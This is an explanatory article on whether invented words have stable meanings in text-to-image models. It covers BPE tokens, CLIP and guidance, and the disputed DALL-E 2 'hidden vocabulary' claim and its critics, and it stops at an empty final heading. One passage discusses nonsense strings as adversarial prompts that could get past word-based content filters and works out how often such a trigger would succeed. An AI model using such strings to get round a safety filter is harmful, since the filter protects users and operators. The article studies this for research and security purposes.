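# Made-up words with apparently stable meanings in text-to-image models

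## How does an image generator handle a word it has never seen?

A text-to-image model generates pictures from a written prompt. The prompt can include made-up words, and some of these seem to produce images of the same subject again and again. In the best-known case, *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (Daras and Dimakis, 2022) reported that OpenAI's model DALL-E 2 drew birds for the invented phrase "Apoploe vesrreaitais", and suggested that the model had a "hidden vocabulary" of such words. Others soon disputed how stable the meanings were, and some constructed their own nonsense prompts, by hand or by algorithm.

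A text-to-image model processes a made-up word in the same way as any other text, and the steps it follows determine what the word can mean. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary and are often parts of words. The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. A neural network called a text encoder turns these into new vectors that take account of neighbouring tokens, and an image generator uses the new vectors to guide how it turns random noise into a picture.

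### Cutting a word into known pieces

The usual way of making tokens comes from machine translation. Translation systems of the mid-2010s typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and relied on a back-up dictionary for any others. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) solved this problem with byte-pair encoding (BPE), a method borrowed from data compression. BPE starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbours in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats for a chosen number of merges, which is its only setting. Common words become single tokens through this merging, while rare words stay split into several.

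Here is a toy example (a real token list takes tens of thousands of merges). Suppose a text contains "owl" five times, "fin" four times, "fowl" three times, "cow" and "finch" twice each, and "tin" once. The starting tokens are the 26 letters.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o + w | 10 | ow |
| 2 | ow + l | 8 | owl |
| 3 | i + n | 7 | in |
| 4 | f + in | 6 | fin |

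The invented word "finowl" appears nowhere in the text, but applying the four merges in order to its letters produces "fin" + "owl". In the same way, "qowlix" becomes "q" + "owl" + "i" + "x". The method can split any string of letters into tokens, because in the worst case it uses single letters, which are tokens too. Sennrich and colleagues found essentially one exception, a character that never occurred in the original text. Their version also marks the end of each word, which the toy example does not. With that mark, the "owl" at the end of "finowl" can be the same token as the word "owl", but the "fin" at the start is a different token from the word "fin".

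For the network, a token is only an entry in a list with an embedding, a vector that represents the token and is adjusted during training. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, the paper behind DALL-E 2, point out that BPE hides the spelling of a caption from the model. Changing one letter of a made-up word, though trivial to a human reader, can therefore replace much of the input. In the toy example, "fimowl" is split into "f" + "i" + "m" + "owl", so the token "fin" is lost.

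It also means that the parts of an invented string already have associations. Millière (2022) noticed in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, for instance, that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" shares its opening tokens with the Latin names of two bird families. But the associations of the separate parts cannot fully explain the string's effect, because the text encoder mixes the parts. In the encoder most relevant here, each token's vector picks up information from the tokens before it. The vector for a marker at the end of the text picks up information from all of them and represents the whole prompt.

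### What it means for a text and an image to be similar

That encoder is half of CLIP, a text encoder and an image encoder that OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the two together on 400 million images and their accompanying text, which they collected from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). The text encoder uses BPE with a list of 49,152 tokens and ignores capitalization.

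Each training step took a batch of N = 32,768 image–caption pairs and computed an embedding for every image and caption. It then compared each image with each caption by cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training raised the similarity of the N real pairs and lowered that of the N² − N mismatched pairs, of which there were over a billion. This trained the model to pick out each image's caption from 32,768 candidates, and each caption's image likewise.

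A high similarity between a text and an image therefore means that the two are a more likely pair than the alternatives, judging by the training data. This similarity is a matter of degree and does not rely on a definition of any word. Captions that suit the same images also tend to lie close together, and Daras and Dimakis meant this kind of closeness when they conjectured that the vector for their phrase lies near the vector for "bird". Even nonsense text gets an embedding, and that embedding is closer to some images than to others.

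An image's embedding can contain a subject that a comparison with captions misses, though. Ramesh and colleagues took an image of a Granny Smith apple with the word "iPod" written over it. Given a choice of three labels, CLIP assigned 99.98% to "iPod" and 0.02% to "Granny Smith". When they generated new pictures from that image's embedding, they got apples with high probability and never iPods. It would therefore be rash to predict what a model will draw for a made-up word from its nearest dictionary word alone.

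### Three ways from text to picture

Two of the three models that appear most in the early work on made-up words generate pictures by diffusion. During training, software adds noise to real pictures, and a network learns to estimate the noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time, with the text as an extra input at every step (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021, *GLIDE*). A number called the seed fixes the random noise, so repeating a prompt with the same settings produces the same picture unless the user changes the seed.

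In DALL-E 2, a network that Ramesh and colleagues call the prior takes the caption and its CLIP text embedding and generates a CLIP image embedding. A diffusion decoder generates a small picture from that image embedding, and two more networks enlarge it to 1,024 pixels a side. The prior is itself partly random, so one caption can lead to several image embeddings. OpenAI's public version had a modified architecture and longer training, so these details may not hold exactly for the system that outsiders tested.

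Stable Diffusion 1.x, an openly released model, has no prior. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, it uses a ready-made CLIP text encoder and keeps a separate vector for each token instead of one for the whole prompt. These vectors enter the denoising network through cross-attention, a mechanism that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues built into it in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). At each place in the unfinished picture, cross-attention gives the tokens weights that add up to one and feeds in the weighted mix of their vectors. *A-STAR* (2023) maps these weights for a prompt with a cat and a bird, and shows that the "cat" token has high weight in the cat's part of the picture and the "bird" token in the bird's. Each piece of a made-up word enters separately in the same way.

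DALL-E mini does not use diffusion. Weights & Biases' *DALL-E Mini Explained* describes it as a small reproduction of the first DALL-E, trained in three days on about 15 million captioned images. A different text encoder, taken from the language model BART, processes the caption. A decoder then picks 256 image tokens one after another, each partly at random, from a list of 16,384, and a final network turns the resulting 16 × 16 grid of tokens into a picture. CLIP is used only at the end, to choose the best 8 of 128 pictures.

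### How a faint association becomes a definite picture

Left alone, a diffusion model often follows its prompt loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, devised. During training the caption is sometimes missing (10% of the time for the later versions of Stable Diffusion 1.x), so that a single network learns to estimate noise both with a caption and without one. During generation it makes both estimates at each step, and the sampler combines them:

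guided prediction = unconditional + s × (conditional − unconditional)

With s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and with s = 1 the result is the plain conditional prediction. Above 1, the result moves past the conditional prediction in the direction the prompt shifted it. The sample code on CompVis's model card sets s to 7.5. At that setting, if the prompt shifts a number in the prediction from 0.50 to 0.52, guidance moves it to 0.65. The formula multiplies a small difference by the same factor whether it comes from a real word or a nonsense string.

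Dieleman (2022), in *Guidance*, explains that guidance, in idealised form, gives a picture x a probability proportional to p(x) × p(prompt | x)^s, where s is the guidance strength. A toy calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that one picture in ten shows a bird when there is no prompt, and that a made-up word fits bird pictures only twice as well as other pictures. Without extra guidance (s = 1), the word raises the share of birds from 10% to about 18%, which few people would notice. At s = 3, the share is 47%. At s = 7.5, the factor of two becomes a factor of 181, and 95% of the pictures show birds.

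The real effect will not follow this arithmetic exactly. Ho and Salimans note that the combined prediction need not correspond to any true probability model, and Dieleman added a correction that guidance acts on the noisy intermediate stages, not on finished pictures. Still, guidance clearly makes images match the prompt more closely and vary less, so a row of near-identical subjects is compatible with a very weak association. This also applies beyond diffusion models, since the larger 2022 version of DALL-E mini had an equivalent, which dalle-mini's model card lists as "super conditioning".

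DALL-E 2 is a partial exception, which matters because the hidden vocabulary was a claim about DALL-E 2. When Ramesh and colleagues held the image embedding fixed and increased guidance in the decoder, with a prompt about a vase of roses, the lighting and shadows improved but the content stayed the same, because the image embedding had already determined the subject. They guided only the decoder in their tests of aesthetic quality, and they report that guiding the prior as well made those results worse. If the public version worked the same way, a weak association would have become a definite subject mostly inside the prior, which has to output the embedding of a particular image however vague the text is. The prior also had a mild selection step, in which it produced two candidates and kept the one closer to the text embedding.

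### Why there is always a picture

None of the three designs has an output that means "this prompt is nonsense". Whatever the prompt, the diffusion models run their denoising steps and produce an array of pixels, and DALL-E mini produces 256 image tokens. A separate filter program may reject a prompt beforehand. Training with missing captions even prepares a model to draw something plausible from no text at all.

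Image generators can also produce pictures from text vectors that correspond to no prompt. In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) averaged the text vectors for pairs of unrelated English nouns, gave the averages to Stable Diffusion, and generated ten pictures from each. For 116 pairs they used the exact midpoint. In 62% of these cases at least two of the ten pictures showed both subjects together, such as a spider in armour, and in 86% each subject appeared in at least two pictures. These percentages depend on the CLIP similarity cut-off used to detect the subjects automatically, but the model still produced recognisable subjects from in-between vectors. A made-up word whose vector falls among those of several familiar words might therefore produce a blend, or one subject under one seed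 and another under the next.

Evidence that a made-up word means something has to come from features that many of its pictures share and that other nonsense of similar length and appearance doesn't produce. A picture being clear and attractive is not evidence that the word means anything.

### Five things that "stable meaning" could require

People who argue about whether a made-up word has a stable meaning often have different requirements in mind. At least five are worth distinguishing, because a word can meet one and fail another.

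1. **The same subject across seeds.** The tester repeats the bare word with fresh noise and counts how many pictures show the supposed subject. This is the least demanding requirement, because guidance narrows the range of pictures for any prompt.

2. **The same subject across surrounding words and styles.** If a word means "bird", then a painting or a cartoon of it should show a bird. The text encoder gives no guarantee of this. In CLIP, the vectors for a word's tokens change with whatever comes before them, so the word after "a painting of" does not enter the generator with the same vectors as the word alone.

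3. **The same subject in combination with other made-up words.** A sentence with two invented nouns should yield both subjects, and ideally the stated relation between them. A failure here is hard to interpret. DALL-E 2 had trouble even with "a red cube on top of a blue cube", so a muddled scene may reflect the model's weakness at composition and not the emptiness of the words.

4. **The same subject in other models.** This is transfer. Daras and Dimakis did not test it, though they asked whether Google's Imagen, which relies on a language model instead of CLIP, might have a similar vocabulary. How much agreement counts for depends on what the models share. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.x both use CLIP text encoders, while DALL-E mini, as Millière notes, has a tokenizer that may cut the same word at different places. Even DALL-E mini is not wholly independent if CLIP has picked out the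 pictures that people get to see.

5. **A link between text drawn in a picture and what that text evokes as a prompt.** DALL-E 2 often drew garbled lettering, and a hidden vocabulary in the strongest sense would require that the garble, typed back in, produce something related to the picture it came from. The architecture supplies no obvious reason for this. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that CLIP's image embedding records the spelling of drawn text only imprecisely, and BPE hides spelling on the input side. CLIP does respond to writing in pictures, as the apple marked "iPod" shows, so a connection is conceivable, but it would have to survive garbled drawing, a human transcription and a fresh split into tokens.

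## What did the hidden vocabulary paper claim about DALL-E 2?

At the end of May 2022, Giannis Daras, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, announced on Twitter that DALL-E 2 had a secret language. His paper with Alexandros Dimakis, a professor there, followed in June. They claimed that some random-looking strings consistently make DALL-E 2 draw the same subject. They also claimed that such strings can be found in the garbled text in DALL-E 2's own pictures, because that text, used as a prompt, produces images related to the original picture's subject. The strings could have stable effects even if their connection to the original pictures were accidental, so the evidence for each claim needs separate attention.

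### From garbled writing to a prompt

DALL-E 2 was bad at writing text in images. When Ramesh and colleagues asked for a sign that says "deep learning", the model struggled to produce coherent text. They point out that it can learn to draw a token only if that token appears written out in its training images. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) asked for Supreme Court justices playing baseball against the FBI. They hadn't requested any text, but DALL-E 2 added gibberish captions.

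Low resolution is probably part of the trouble. In the design that Ramesh and colleagues published, the decoder first draws a picture only 64 pixels wide, and two other networks enlarge it without receiving the prompt. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" has 20 characters, counting the space, so on a single line each would get at most about three pixels of width, too few to tell many letters apart. The enlarging networks would then determine much of the exact spelling, with only the small picture to indicate the subject. This makes a systematic link between spelling and subject less likely, though OpenAI's public version may have worked differently.

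Daras and Dimakis started by prompting DALL-E 2 for an image that should contain writing about a known subject, such as a book with the word "vegetables" on it, two people talking about vegetables with subtitles, or the word in ten languages. They read the resulting garbled text by eye, typed it into DALL-E 2 as a new prompt, and looked at the images it generated.

The main example in "Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2" began with the prompt "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles". The paper transcribed the text in the resulting picture as "Vicootes" and "Apoploe vesrreaitais". As a prompt on its own, "Vicootes" produced dishes with vegetables, which fitted the original request. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds, which did not fit it, and the paper suggested that the farmers were talking about birds that were messing with their vegetables.

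That explanation is appealing, but it came after the result. Someone could have told an equally good story about farmers if the phrase had produced images of rain, tractors or a market stall. Only one of the two strings produced images of the subject named in the prompt.

Reading the text by eye adds some uncertainty, since many letters were distorted. Daras's web page about the paper spells the bird phrase two ways, with "vesrreaitars" in one place and "vesrreaitais" in the others. This may be a typing error, but changing one letter could have given DALL-E 2 noticeably different tokens.

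### What each string produced

These are the main results, with the strength that the paper or the authors' summary gives them:

| Prompt | Reported pictures | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Vicootes | Dishes with vegetables | No count |
| Apoploe vesrreaitais | Birds, sometimes other flying creatures | Most pictures, total not given |
| Painting of Apoploe vesrreaitais | A painting of a bird | No count |
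| Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons | Bugs or pests | About half the pictures |
| Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons | Birds eating bugs | Some pictures |
| Wa ch zod rea | Seafood | No count |

Daras and Dimakis found the bird phrase much more robust than their other discoveries, and it kept working when they asked for different artistic styles. For those tests they gave its meaning as "something that flies", a looser standard than "birds". A picture of a butterfly meets that standard, but it would also count as a success for the phrase that supposedly means bugs.

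The evidence for the bug phrase is weaker. *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the other half of the phrase's pictures as an apparently random assortment of other creatures, so "animal" would describe its effect better than "bug" does. The bird phrase produced animals too. If DALL-E 2 tends to draw animals when given long, vaguely Latin-looking nonsense, both results are less surprising, and the paper has no test that would rule this out.

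Daras and Dimakis used the "eating" prompt to test whether the invented words could combine in a sentence as ordinary words do. Some of the images showed birds eating bugs. However, "eating" is an English word, and insects are among the most common things that birds eat in photographs. Once the opening phrase had produced a bird, "eating" could have led the model to add an insect with little help from the four words that follow. This could be checked by keeping the start of the prompt and replacing those four words with other nonsense. If the birds still ate bugs, the original four words would not be needed to explain the bugs.

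Failures in some of the pictures are weak evidence against the invented words, because DALL-E 2 was also weak at composition when prompted in plain English. Marcus and colleagues generated ten pictures for each of fourteen deliberately difficult prompts, and no prompt produced ten correct pictures. For a scene with a donkey, an octopus, a rope and a jumping cat, no picture had more than one of the requested relations right. A fair test of the "eating" prompt would have compared its success rate with that of "birds eating bugs" in English.

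The whale example came from the prompt "Two whales talking about food, with subtitles". Daras and Dimakis read the text in the picture as "Wa ch zod rea", and when they used that as a prompt, they got pictures of seafood. They took this to mean that the whales were talking about their food. Seafood is a better match than birds were in the farmers example, since it fits both the whales and the food in the original prompt. But pictures of whales, fish, the ocean or a plate of pasta would also have looked like matches, and nobody had decided beforehand which results would count.

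### Missing counts, controls and failures

Daras and Dimakis acknowledge that the method does not always work and that text from a picture sometimes gives random images when used as a prompt. To get results, they selected particular words from the text and tried different outputs, and finding robust phrases took "a lot of experimentation". They also had only query access, so they could enter prompts and see pictures but could not inspect the text encoder or the vectors inside the model.

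"Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2" does not report how many strings were tried, so it is hard to know how impressive the successes are. Suppose, using invented figures, that one nonsense string in twenty happens to give a single subject in most of its pictures, wherever the string came from. Someone who tries 60 strings should expect to find three of these, and has a 95% chance of finding at least one. A paper that reported only those three would look much like evidence of a hidden vocabulary. A complete list of the attempts, including the failures, would let readers judge whether the method works more often than chance.

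DALL-E 2 produced ten pictures per prompt by default when Marcus and colleagues tested it in April 2022. If "about half" meant five pictures out of ten, the true share of pictures showing bugs could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters. HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language* reports that Daras offered further evidence only after the research analyst Benjamin Hilton and others had disputed the examples.

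Similar pictures alone are weak evidence that a made-up word has a stable meaning, because DALL-E 2 gave pictures a shared style even when the prompt didn't ask for one. In all the examples Marcus and colleagues tried, the ten pictures for a prompt shared one artistic style, even though only one of the prompts specified a style. For instance, a prompt about Abraham Lincoln and George Washington exercising produced ten pictures in the manner of early nineteenth-century cartoonists.

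The most important omission is a control set of random strings, similar in length and appearance, that did not come from DALL-E 2's pictures. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach raised this issue in a thread on the day of the announcement, though not in terms of controls. Bach (2022) accepted that the bird phrase produces birds but called its connection to the garbled text spurious. He argued that the drawn text is different every time and that random strings in general can point to consistent regions of the embedding space.

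Bach reported no measurements in the thread either. He described a system that starts from noise and adjusts the picture to match the text as closely as possible, which fits older generators steered by CLIP better than DALL-E 2. His objection doesn't depend on that description. If random strings produce consistent subjects as often as strings transcribed from the pictures, the transcribed strings have no special status.

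It would have been easy to test whether the writing in a picture is linked to the picture's subject. One could collect strings from pictures of subjects such as vegetables, whales and aeroplanes, use them as prompts, and show the resulting images to people who don't know where each string came from. If they guessed the original subjects better than chance, that would support the link. The test would also prevent anyone from inventing a connection afterwards, such as a story about birds in a vegetable patch.

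### From "secret language" to "hidden vocabulary"

The announcement used the phrase "secret language", and news coverage repeated it. Analytics India Magazine's *When AI has a secret language* compared the finding to a 2017 episode in which Facebook chatbots had supposedly invented a language. After comments on the announcement, Daras and Dimakis titled the paper *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* and kept that title when it appeared at a workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS later in 2022.

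The new name is a smaller claim, because a vocabulary requires only that certain strings go with certain subjects, while a language also needs some regular way of combining them. The paper's main evidence of combination was the single "eating" sentence, which used English grammar. Even the abstract says only that DALL-E 2 "seems to have" a vocabulary and that the bug phrase "sometimes" has its meaning.

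The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language*, published soon after the paper, agreed that "vocabulary" was probably the more accurate word but said even that was uncertain. Only a handful of researchers and artists had access to DALL-E 2 at the time, so most readers could not try the phrases themselves. People with access also tended to share only the most striking of the many pictures they generated.

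Daras's web page for the workshop paper still uses the earlier wording, referring to "the DALLE-2 language" and saying that some of its words can be learned. Rachael Tatman, a language technology educator quoted in Analytics India Magazine, found the paper helpful because it showed how easily people see things in a "language-y" way. The story of the farmers is a fair example. It treats text in a picture as a conversation between the people in it, but the experiment had shown only that one string led to vegetables and another to birds.

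### The authors' explanation, and why they thought it mattered

Daras and Dimakis conjectured that their strings are adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder. An adversarial example is an input, usually constructed on purpose, that a model handles in a way no person would expect. In this case, the encoder would give "Apoploe vesrreaitais" a vector close to that of "bird", and the rest of DALL-E 2 would process the two in much the same way.

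This is plausible, but the paper could not test it, because query access shows only the final pictures, not the vectors. In the published design, the decoder can also take in the caption through its own text encoder, bypassing the text embedding. Ramesh and colleagues kept this route in the hope that it would capture aspects of language that CLIP misses, but found that it helped little. A nonsense string could in principle have some of its effect through this route.

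The conjecture also leaves half of the original claim unexplained, because it doesn't show why DALL-E 2 should write such strings into its pictures. If a string's vector lies near "bird", that explains the birds whether the string came from a picture of farmers or from random typing. It also doesn't explain why this string rather than another should land near "bird". Others soon suggested that its resemblance to Latin bird names was responsible.

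Daras and Dimakis thought the finding mattered even if the method rarely succeeds. They argued that occasional, wildly unpredictable behavior is a concern even if it takes a gibberish prompt to trigger it, especially in some applications. DALL-E 2's content filter had apparently refused a prompt from Marcus and colleagues because "tug-of-war" contains "war", and Daras and Dimakis worried that nonsense strings might get past filters that work on words.

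This argument holds despite most of the criticism above, since it needs only a few strings with surprising effects, not a whole vocabulary. Its force depends on how the model is used. Marcus and colleagues note that an artist who picks the best of ten pictures can tolerate many failures, while a safety-critical application requires a much higher standard. Drawing a bird in response to gibberish is not obviously a failure, since the model has to draw something. A stronger reason for concern, given in The Conversation, is that a model that assigns unintended meanings to nonsense might do the same with real words. The paper's experiments do not address that possibility, because apart from the style tests and the word "eating" they examined what DALL-E 2 did with nonsense.

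## Do the made-up words keep their meanings when others test them?

Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst with access to DALL-E 2, tried the phrases on 31 May 2022, the day Daras announced them, and posted the results on Twitter. Used alone, "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds every time. But the phrase for bugs produced all sorts of animals, and all three main phrases produced different subjects when Hilton added a word or two about style. Daras replied on 3 June with new examples and argued that made-up words can matter even if they don't work every time.

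### Adding a style to each phrase

"Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", the supposed phrase for bugs or pests, gave Hilton many kinds of animal when it was the whole prompt. Daras and Dimakis had found something close to this, getting bugs only about half the time. The supposed meaning held up less well when Hilton added words to the prompt. Adding "3d render" produced sea-related things, which Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand* describes as undersea creatures and rocks, and adding "cartoon" or "painting" produced grandmothers.

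The phrase fails as a word for bugs, because it produced pictures of grandmothers. It may still have affected the pictures, since neither "cartoon" nor "painting" suggests grandmothers. Perhaps it had a definite effect in each context, but not the same one. One could test this by combining the same style words with other nonsense phrases and seeing whether the grandmothers disappear.

The text encoder could easily cause this kind of switch. It mixes information from all the words in a prompt, so if a made-up phrase is only slightly closer to bugs than to several other subjects, adding a word can change which subject is closest. A real word like "bug" is much more strongly associated with its subject, so a style word is unlikely to override it.

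The bird phrase did best, but it also failed when Hilton added a style. Hilton's prompts for a cartoon or a 3D render produced bugs and no birds, but Daras and Dimakis reported cartoon birds from prompts like "An image of a cartoon apoploe vesrreaitais". Both results could be right. *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, an early user's account from 2022, found that the model was often sensitive to exact wording, so "in the style of" a film studio and "screenshot from" one of its films could give very different pictures. Daras and Dimakis also noticed flying insects among their own styled pictures. They suggested that the phrase means "something that flies", and if so, Hilton's bugs support that meaning provided they have wings.

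When Hilton prompted for "Vicootes", the word for vegetables, in different styles, the subject of the images changed with each style. A painting of vegetables should still show vegetables, so the word clearly fails the second requirement for a stable meaning, that the subject stays the same when the surrounding words change.

Even ordinary English prompts drift somewhat when a style is added. In *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, a coffee shop in the style of the painter Alphonse Mucha looked like a lady's parlour, with a woman in a long period dress, while the version in the style of a Miyazaki film mostly put the character in a casual sweatshirt. But these changes in clothes and furniture suit the named artist and are much smaller than a change from bugs to grandmothers. The best benchmark would be to run "bird", "bug" and "vegetables" through the same styles and count the failures. If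 "cartoon bird" gives a bird nearly every time, style words can't explain what happened to the bird phrase.

The Conversation mentions two more signs of fragility. Removing single characters from the made-up words seemed to corrupt the pictures in very specific ways, and the words did not necessarily combine into coherent scenes.

Hilton's best guess was random chance, or possibly that the bird phrase looks like a Latin species name. Vice quotes Hilton as saying the results looked more like "stochastic, random noise" than a secret language. That description fits "Vicootes" reasonably well, but it is a poor fit for the bird phrase, which produced birds every time. Hilton's own concession on this point is the best independent evidence that at least one of the phrases had a real effect.

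### How much does a made-up word have to do?

Daras replied that an adversarial prompt need not always work. This is true for security. Suppose a string produces a forbidden subject in 40% of pictures. Someone who generates ten pictures has a 99% chance of getting at least one with that subject, so the string would be useful for getting around a word filter even though most of its pictures are harmless.

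A vocabulary needs more than that. People can use "bird" to ask for a bird because it nearly always works, even in new sentences. If a string gives birds in some pictures and unrelated things in the rest, one could call it an unreliable trigger for birds, but it would be odd to say it means "bird". So this part of the reply supports the security concern much better than it supports the paper's title.

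Daras also distinguished between easy, neutral and hard contexts. Surrounding words can favour a subject, leave it alone or pull the picture towards something else, and a weak association won't hold in every context. But if a context counts as hard because the made-up word failed in it, no failure can count against the word. Testing the ordinary word first would avoid this. If "3d render of a bug" gives bugs and "3d render" with the Contarra phrase gives rocks, the failure is due to the phrase, because "3d render" isn't a hard context for bugs.

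Easy contexts have the opposite problem. The expected image may appear mostly because of the other words in the prompt, as may have happened with "eating" in the original paper's sentence about birds eating bugs.

The most useful part of the reply was its counts. For three new words, "tiboer", "doitcdces" and "comafuruder", about four pictures in ten matched the subject that Daras associated with the word. That is a modest success rate, but it could still be far above what nonsense words usually produce. The reply also had counts for Apodidae, the real name of a bird family, which bear on where the bird phrase gets its meaning.

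### Could luck explain four out of ten?

Take sport as an example of a subject. Assume that 5% of the pictures from arbitrary strings show sport, and that each picture is an independent draw. The chance that exactly k of ten pictures show sport is then

P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures out of ten. Adding this up from k = 4 to k = 10 gives about 0.001. If someone picked one string and one subject in advance and got four matches, luck would be a very poor explanation.

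But Daras and Dimakis kept the strings that gave consistent pictures, and they did not fix the subject in advance either, as the surprise birds show. If their search covered 500 independent pairs of a string and a subject, for instance 50 strings with ten possible subjects each, we would expect 500 × 0.001, or about 0.5, false hits. The chance of at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.00103)^500, or about 40%.

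The 5% and the 500 are both assumptions, chosen only to illustrate the problem. The figure of 500 may seem high, but anyone who looks at ten pictures and asks what they have in common is checking many subjects at once. The result depends even more on the first assumption:

| Assumed share of pictures showing the subject anyway | Chance of 4 or more in 10, for one pair | Expected false hits in 500 pairs | Chance of at least one |
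|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.00003 | 0.02 | 1.5% |
| 5% | 0.001 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 8% | 0.006 | 2.9 | 95% |
| 10% | 0.013 | 6.4 | 99.8% |

Four matches would be impressive for a narrow subject like lighthouses, which would be far below 2%, but would mean almost nothing for a broad subject like food or animals, which could well be above 10%.

Daras had three such words. With the 5% assumption, the chance of three or more false hits among 500 pairs is only about 1.6%. With 8%, the expected number is three. Selection can therefore easily explain a single result of four in ten, but it can explain all three only if the subjects were fairly common or the search covered more than 500 pairs.

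Generating more pictures would settle this with little effort. Suppose someone generates ten new pictures from a string that has already scored four. If the string's true rate is 40%, there is a 95% chance that at least two of the new pictures will match. If the first score was luck and the true rate is 5%, the chance is only 9%. Selection doesn't bias the new result because the string and the subject were chosen beforehand.

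Selection cannot explain ten out of ten in the same way. If 5% of all pictures from nonsense showed birds, the chance of ten out of ten for one pair would be about 1 in 10 trillion. Even if the rate were 30%, which is surely too high, the chance of finding ten out of ten among 500 pairs would be about 0.3%. If Hilton's "every time" covers at least one set of ten pictures, the bird phrase did not produce birds by luck.

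The calculation shows that the bird phrase leads to birds, but not that the phrase is unusual among nonsense strings or that its origin matters. It treats the pictures for a string as separate draws from one large pool, but they all start from the same text. If most arbitrary strings each tend to produce a single subject, then getting the same subject in ten out of ten pictures could be common, with the subject varying from string to string.

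### Does the writing in a picture mean anything?

The more surprising part of the original claim was that the phrases came from text the model itself had drawn. For example, Daras and Dimakis wrote that the model often draws airplanes when given the gibberish it drew for "An image of the word airplane". Their paper doesn't include the gibberish or the pictures for this example.

It gives more detail for the picture of whales talking about food, whose words produced images of seafood when used as a prompt. The transcription is a problem, though, because the paper has "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", which it says may only be close to the text in the picture, while Daras's web page has "Wa ch zod rea". The extra word would change the tokens a good deal.

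Hilton repeated the whale prompt and got a picture with different writing, "Evve waeles". Using that text as a prompt produced images of a dessert, footballers, animals and a kettle. This was only one attempt, and critics can select striking failures just as enthusiasts can select striking successes. Still, with four such different subjects, anyone looking for a connection could have picked the dessert because it is food, or the animals because they are close to whales.

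The new writing fits Bach's objection that the drawn strings are different every time. Bach argued that DALL-E 2 could not compose a scene finely enough to spell consistently, so it pieced together letters and parts of letters into what was in effect a random string each time. The strings also varied in the original experiments. The farmers prompt produced "Vicootes" and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" one time, and the bug phrase, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", when Daras and Dimakis ran it again.

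Different strings do not by themselves rule out a connection, because a hidden vocabulary could have many strings for the same subject, just as English has many words for food. But then most of the new strings should lead back to the original subject, and "Evve waeles" did not. Bach also granted that the drawn strings are somewhat similar to what the prompt asks for, and "waeles" does look like "whales".

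That resemblance may be most of the story. AI Weirdness' *Reading tea leaves* describes a series of informal tests on DALL-E 2, which started from prompts such as "A message in the tea leaves at the bottom of a cup" and typed the resulting text back in:

| Subject of the first prompt | Text in the picture | What it produced as a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Message in tea leaves | Te at Ecnge | Cups of tea, tea growing in mountains, a stork |
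| Lucky Charms marshmallow shapes | lramioicss | One picture with marshmallows, five others perhaps of foods |
| Lucky Charms marshmallow shapes | crammmuts | Food, often small and round or in bowls |
| List of common mammals | cnlomeno | Pieces of food, grand architecture |
| List of common mammals | Callmas | Snails, pinecones, walnuts |

The tea and cereal prompts did fairly well and the mammals did badly. "Te at Ecnge" contains nearly all of the word "tea", so it could succeed without having a secret meaning. On another try, messages from the tea leaves produced pictures of energy drinks and plates of food. Food also appeared for a mammal label, so its appearance for cereal is weaker evidence of a stable meaning. "wltlttf", a string from an old program for naming paint colours, produced a clear and recognisable set of pictures although DALL-E 2 had never drawn it. AI Weirdness concluded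 that clear pictures do not distinguish the drawn text from random text, but still guessed that the drawn text is not random.

Both conclusions can be true. DALL-E 2 was built to produce pictures that fit the prompt, and lettering that looks a bit like the prompt's words fits better than other lettering. The "list of common mammals" included the labels "Commmals" and "Almals". If somebody types such a word back in, it may share tokens with the real word or a related word, and the original subject may return. The drawn text would then have a real connection to the prompt, but through misspelled English rather than a vocabulary of the model's own. The connection would also be patchy, as the results are, because a misspelling can easily split into quite different tokens.

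Later models show the first half of this process clearly. *StepX-OPD* (2026) examined the text that models drew when prompted for scenes with no surface that could carry writing. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew text in 166 pictures, and in 21 of them (13%) the text repeated part of the prompt. After further training, it drew text in 699 pictures, with repetition in 218 (31%). The test for repetition required two neighbouring content words from the prompt, or six characters in a row, so it would have missed "waeles". Unrequested text is therefore sometimes a copy of the prompt, and badly copied text could easily be mistaken for a code.

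None of this would explain why a prompt about farmers and vegetables produced "Apoploe vesrreaitais", which has no obvious resemblance to either word. The best available explanation still seems to be Bach's, that the string happened to produce birds and had no connection to the farmers.

### Why DALL-E 2 spelled so badly

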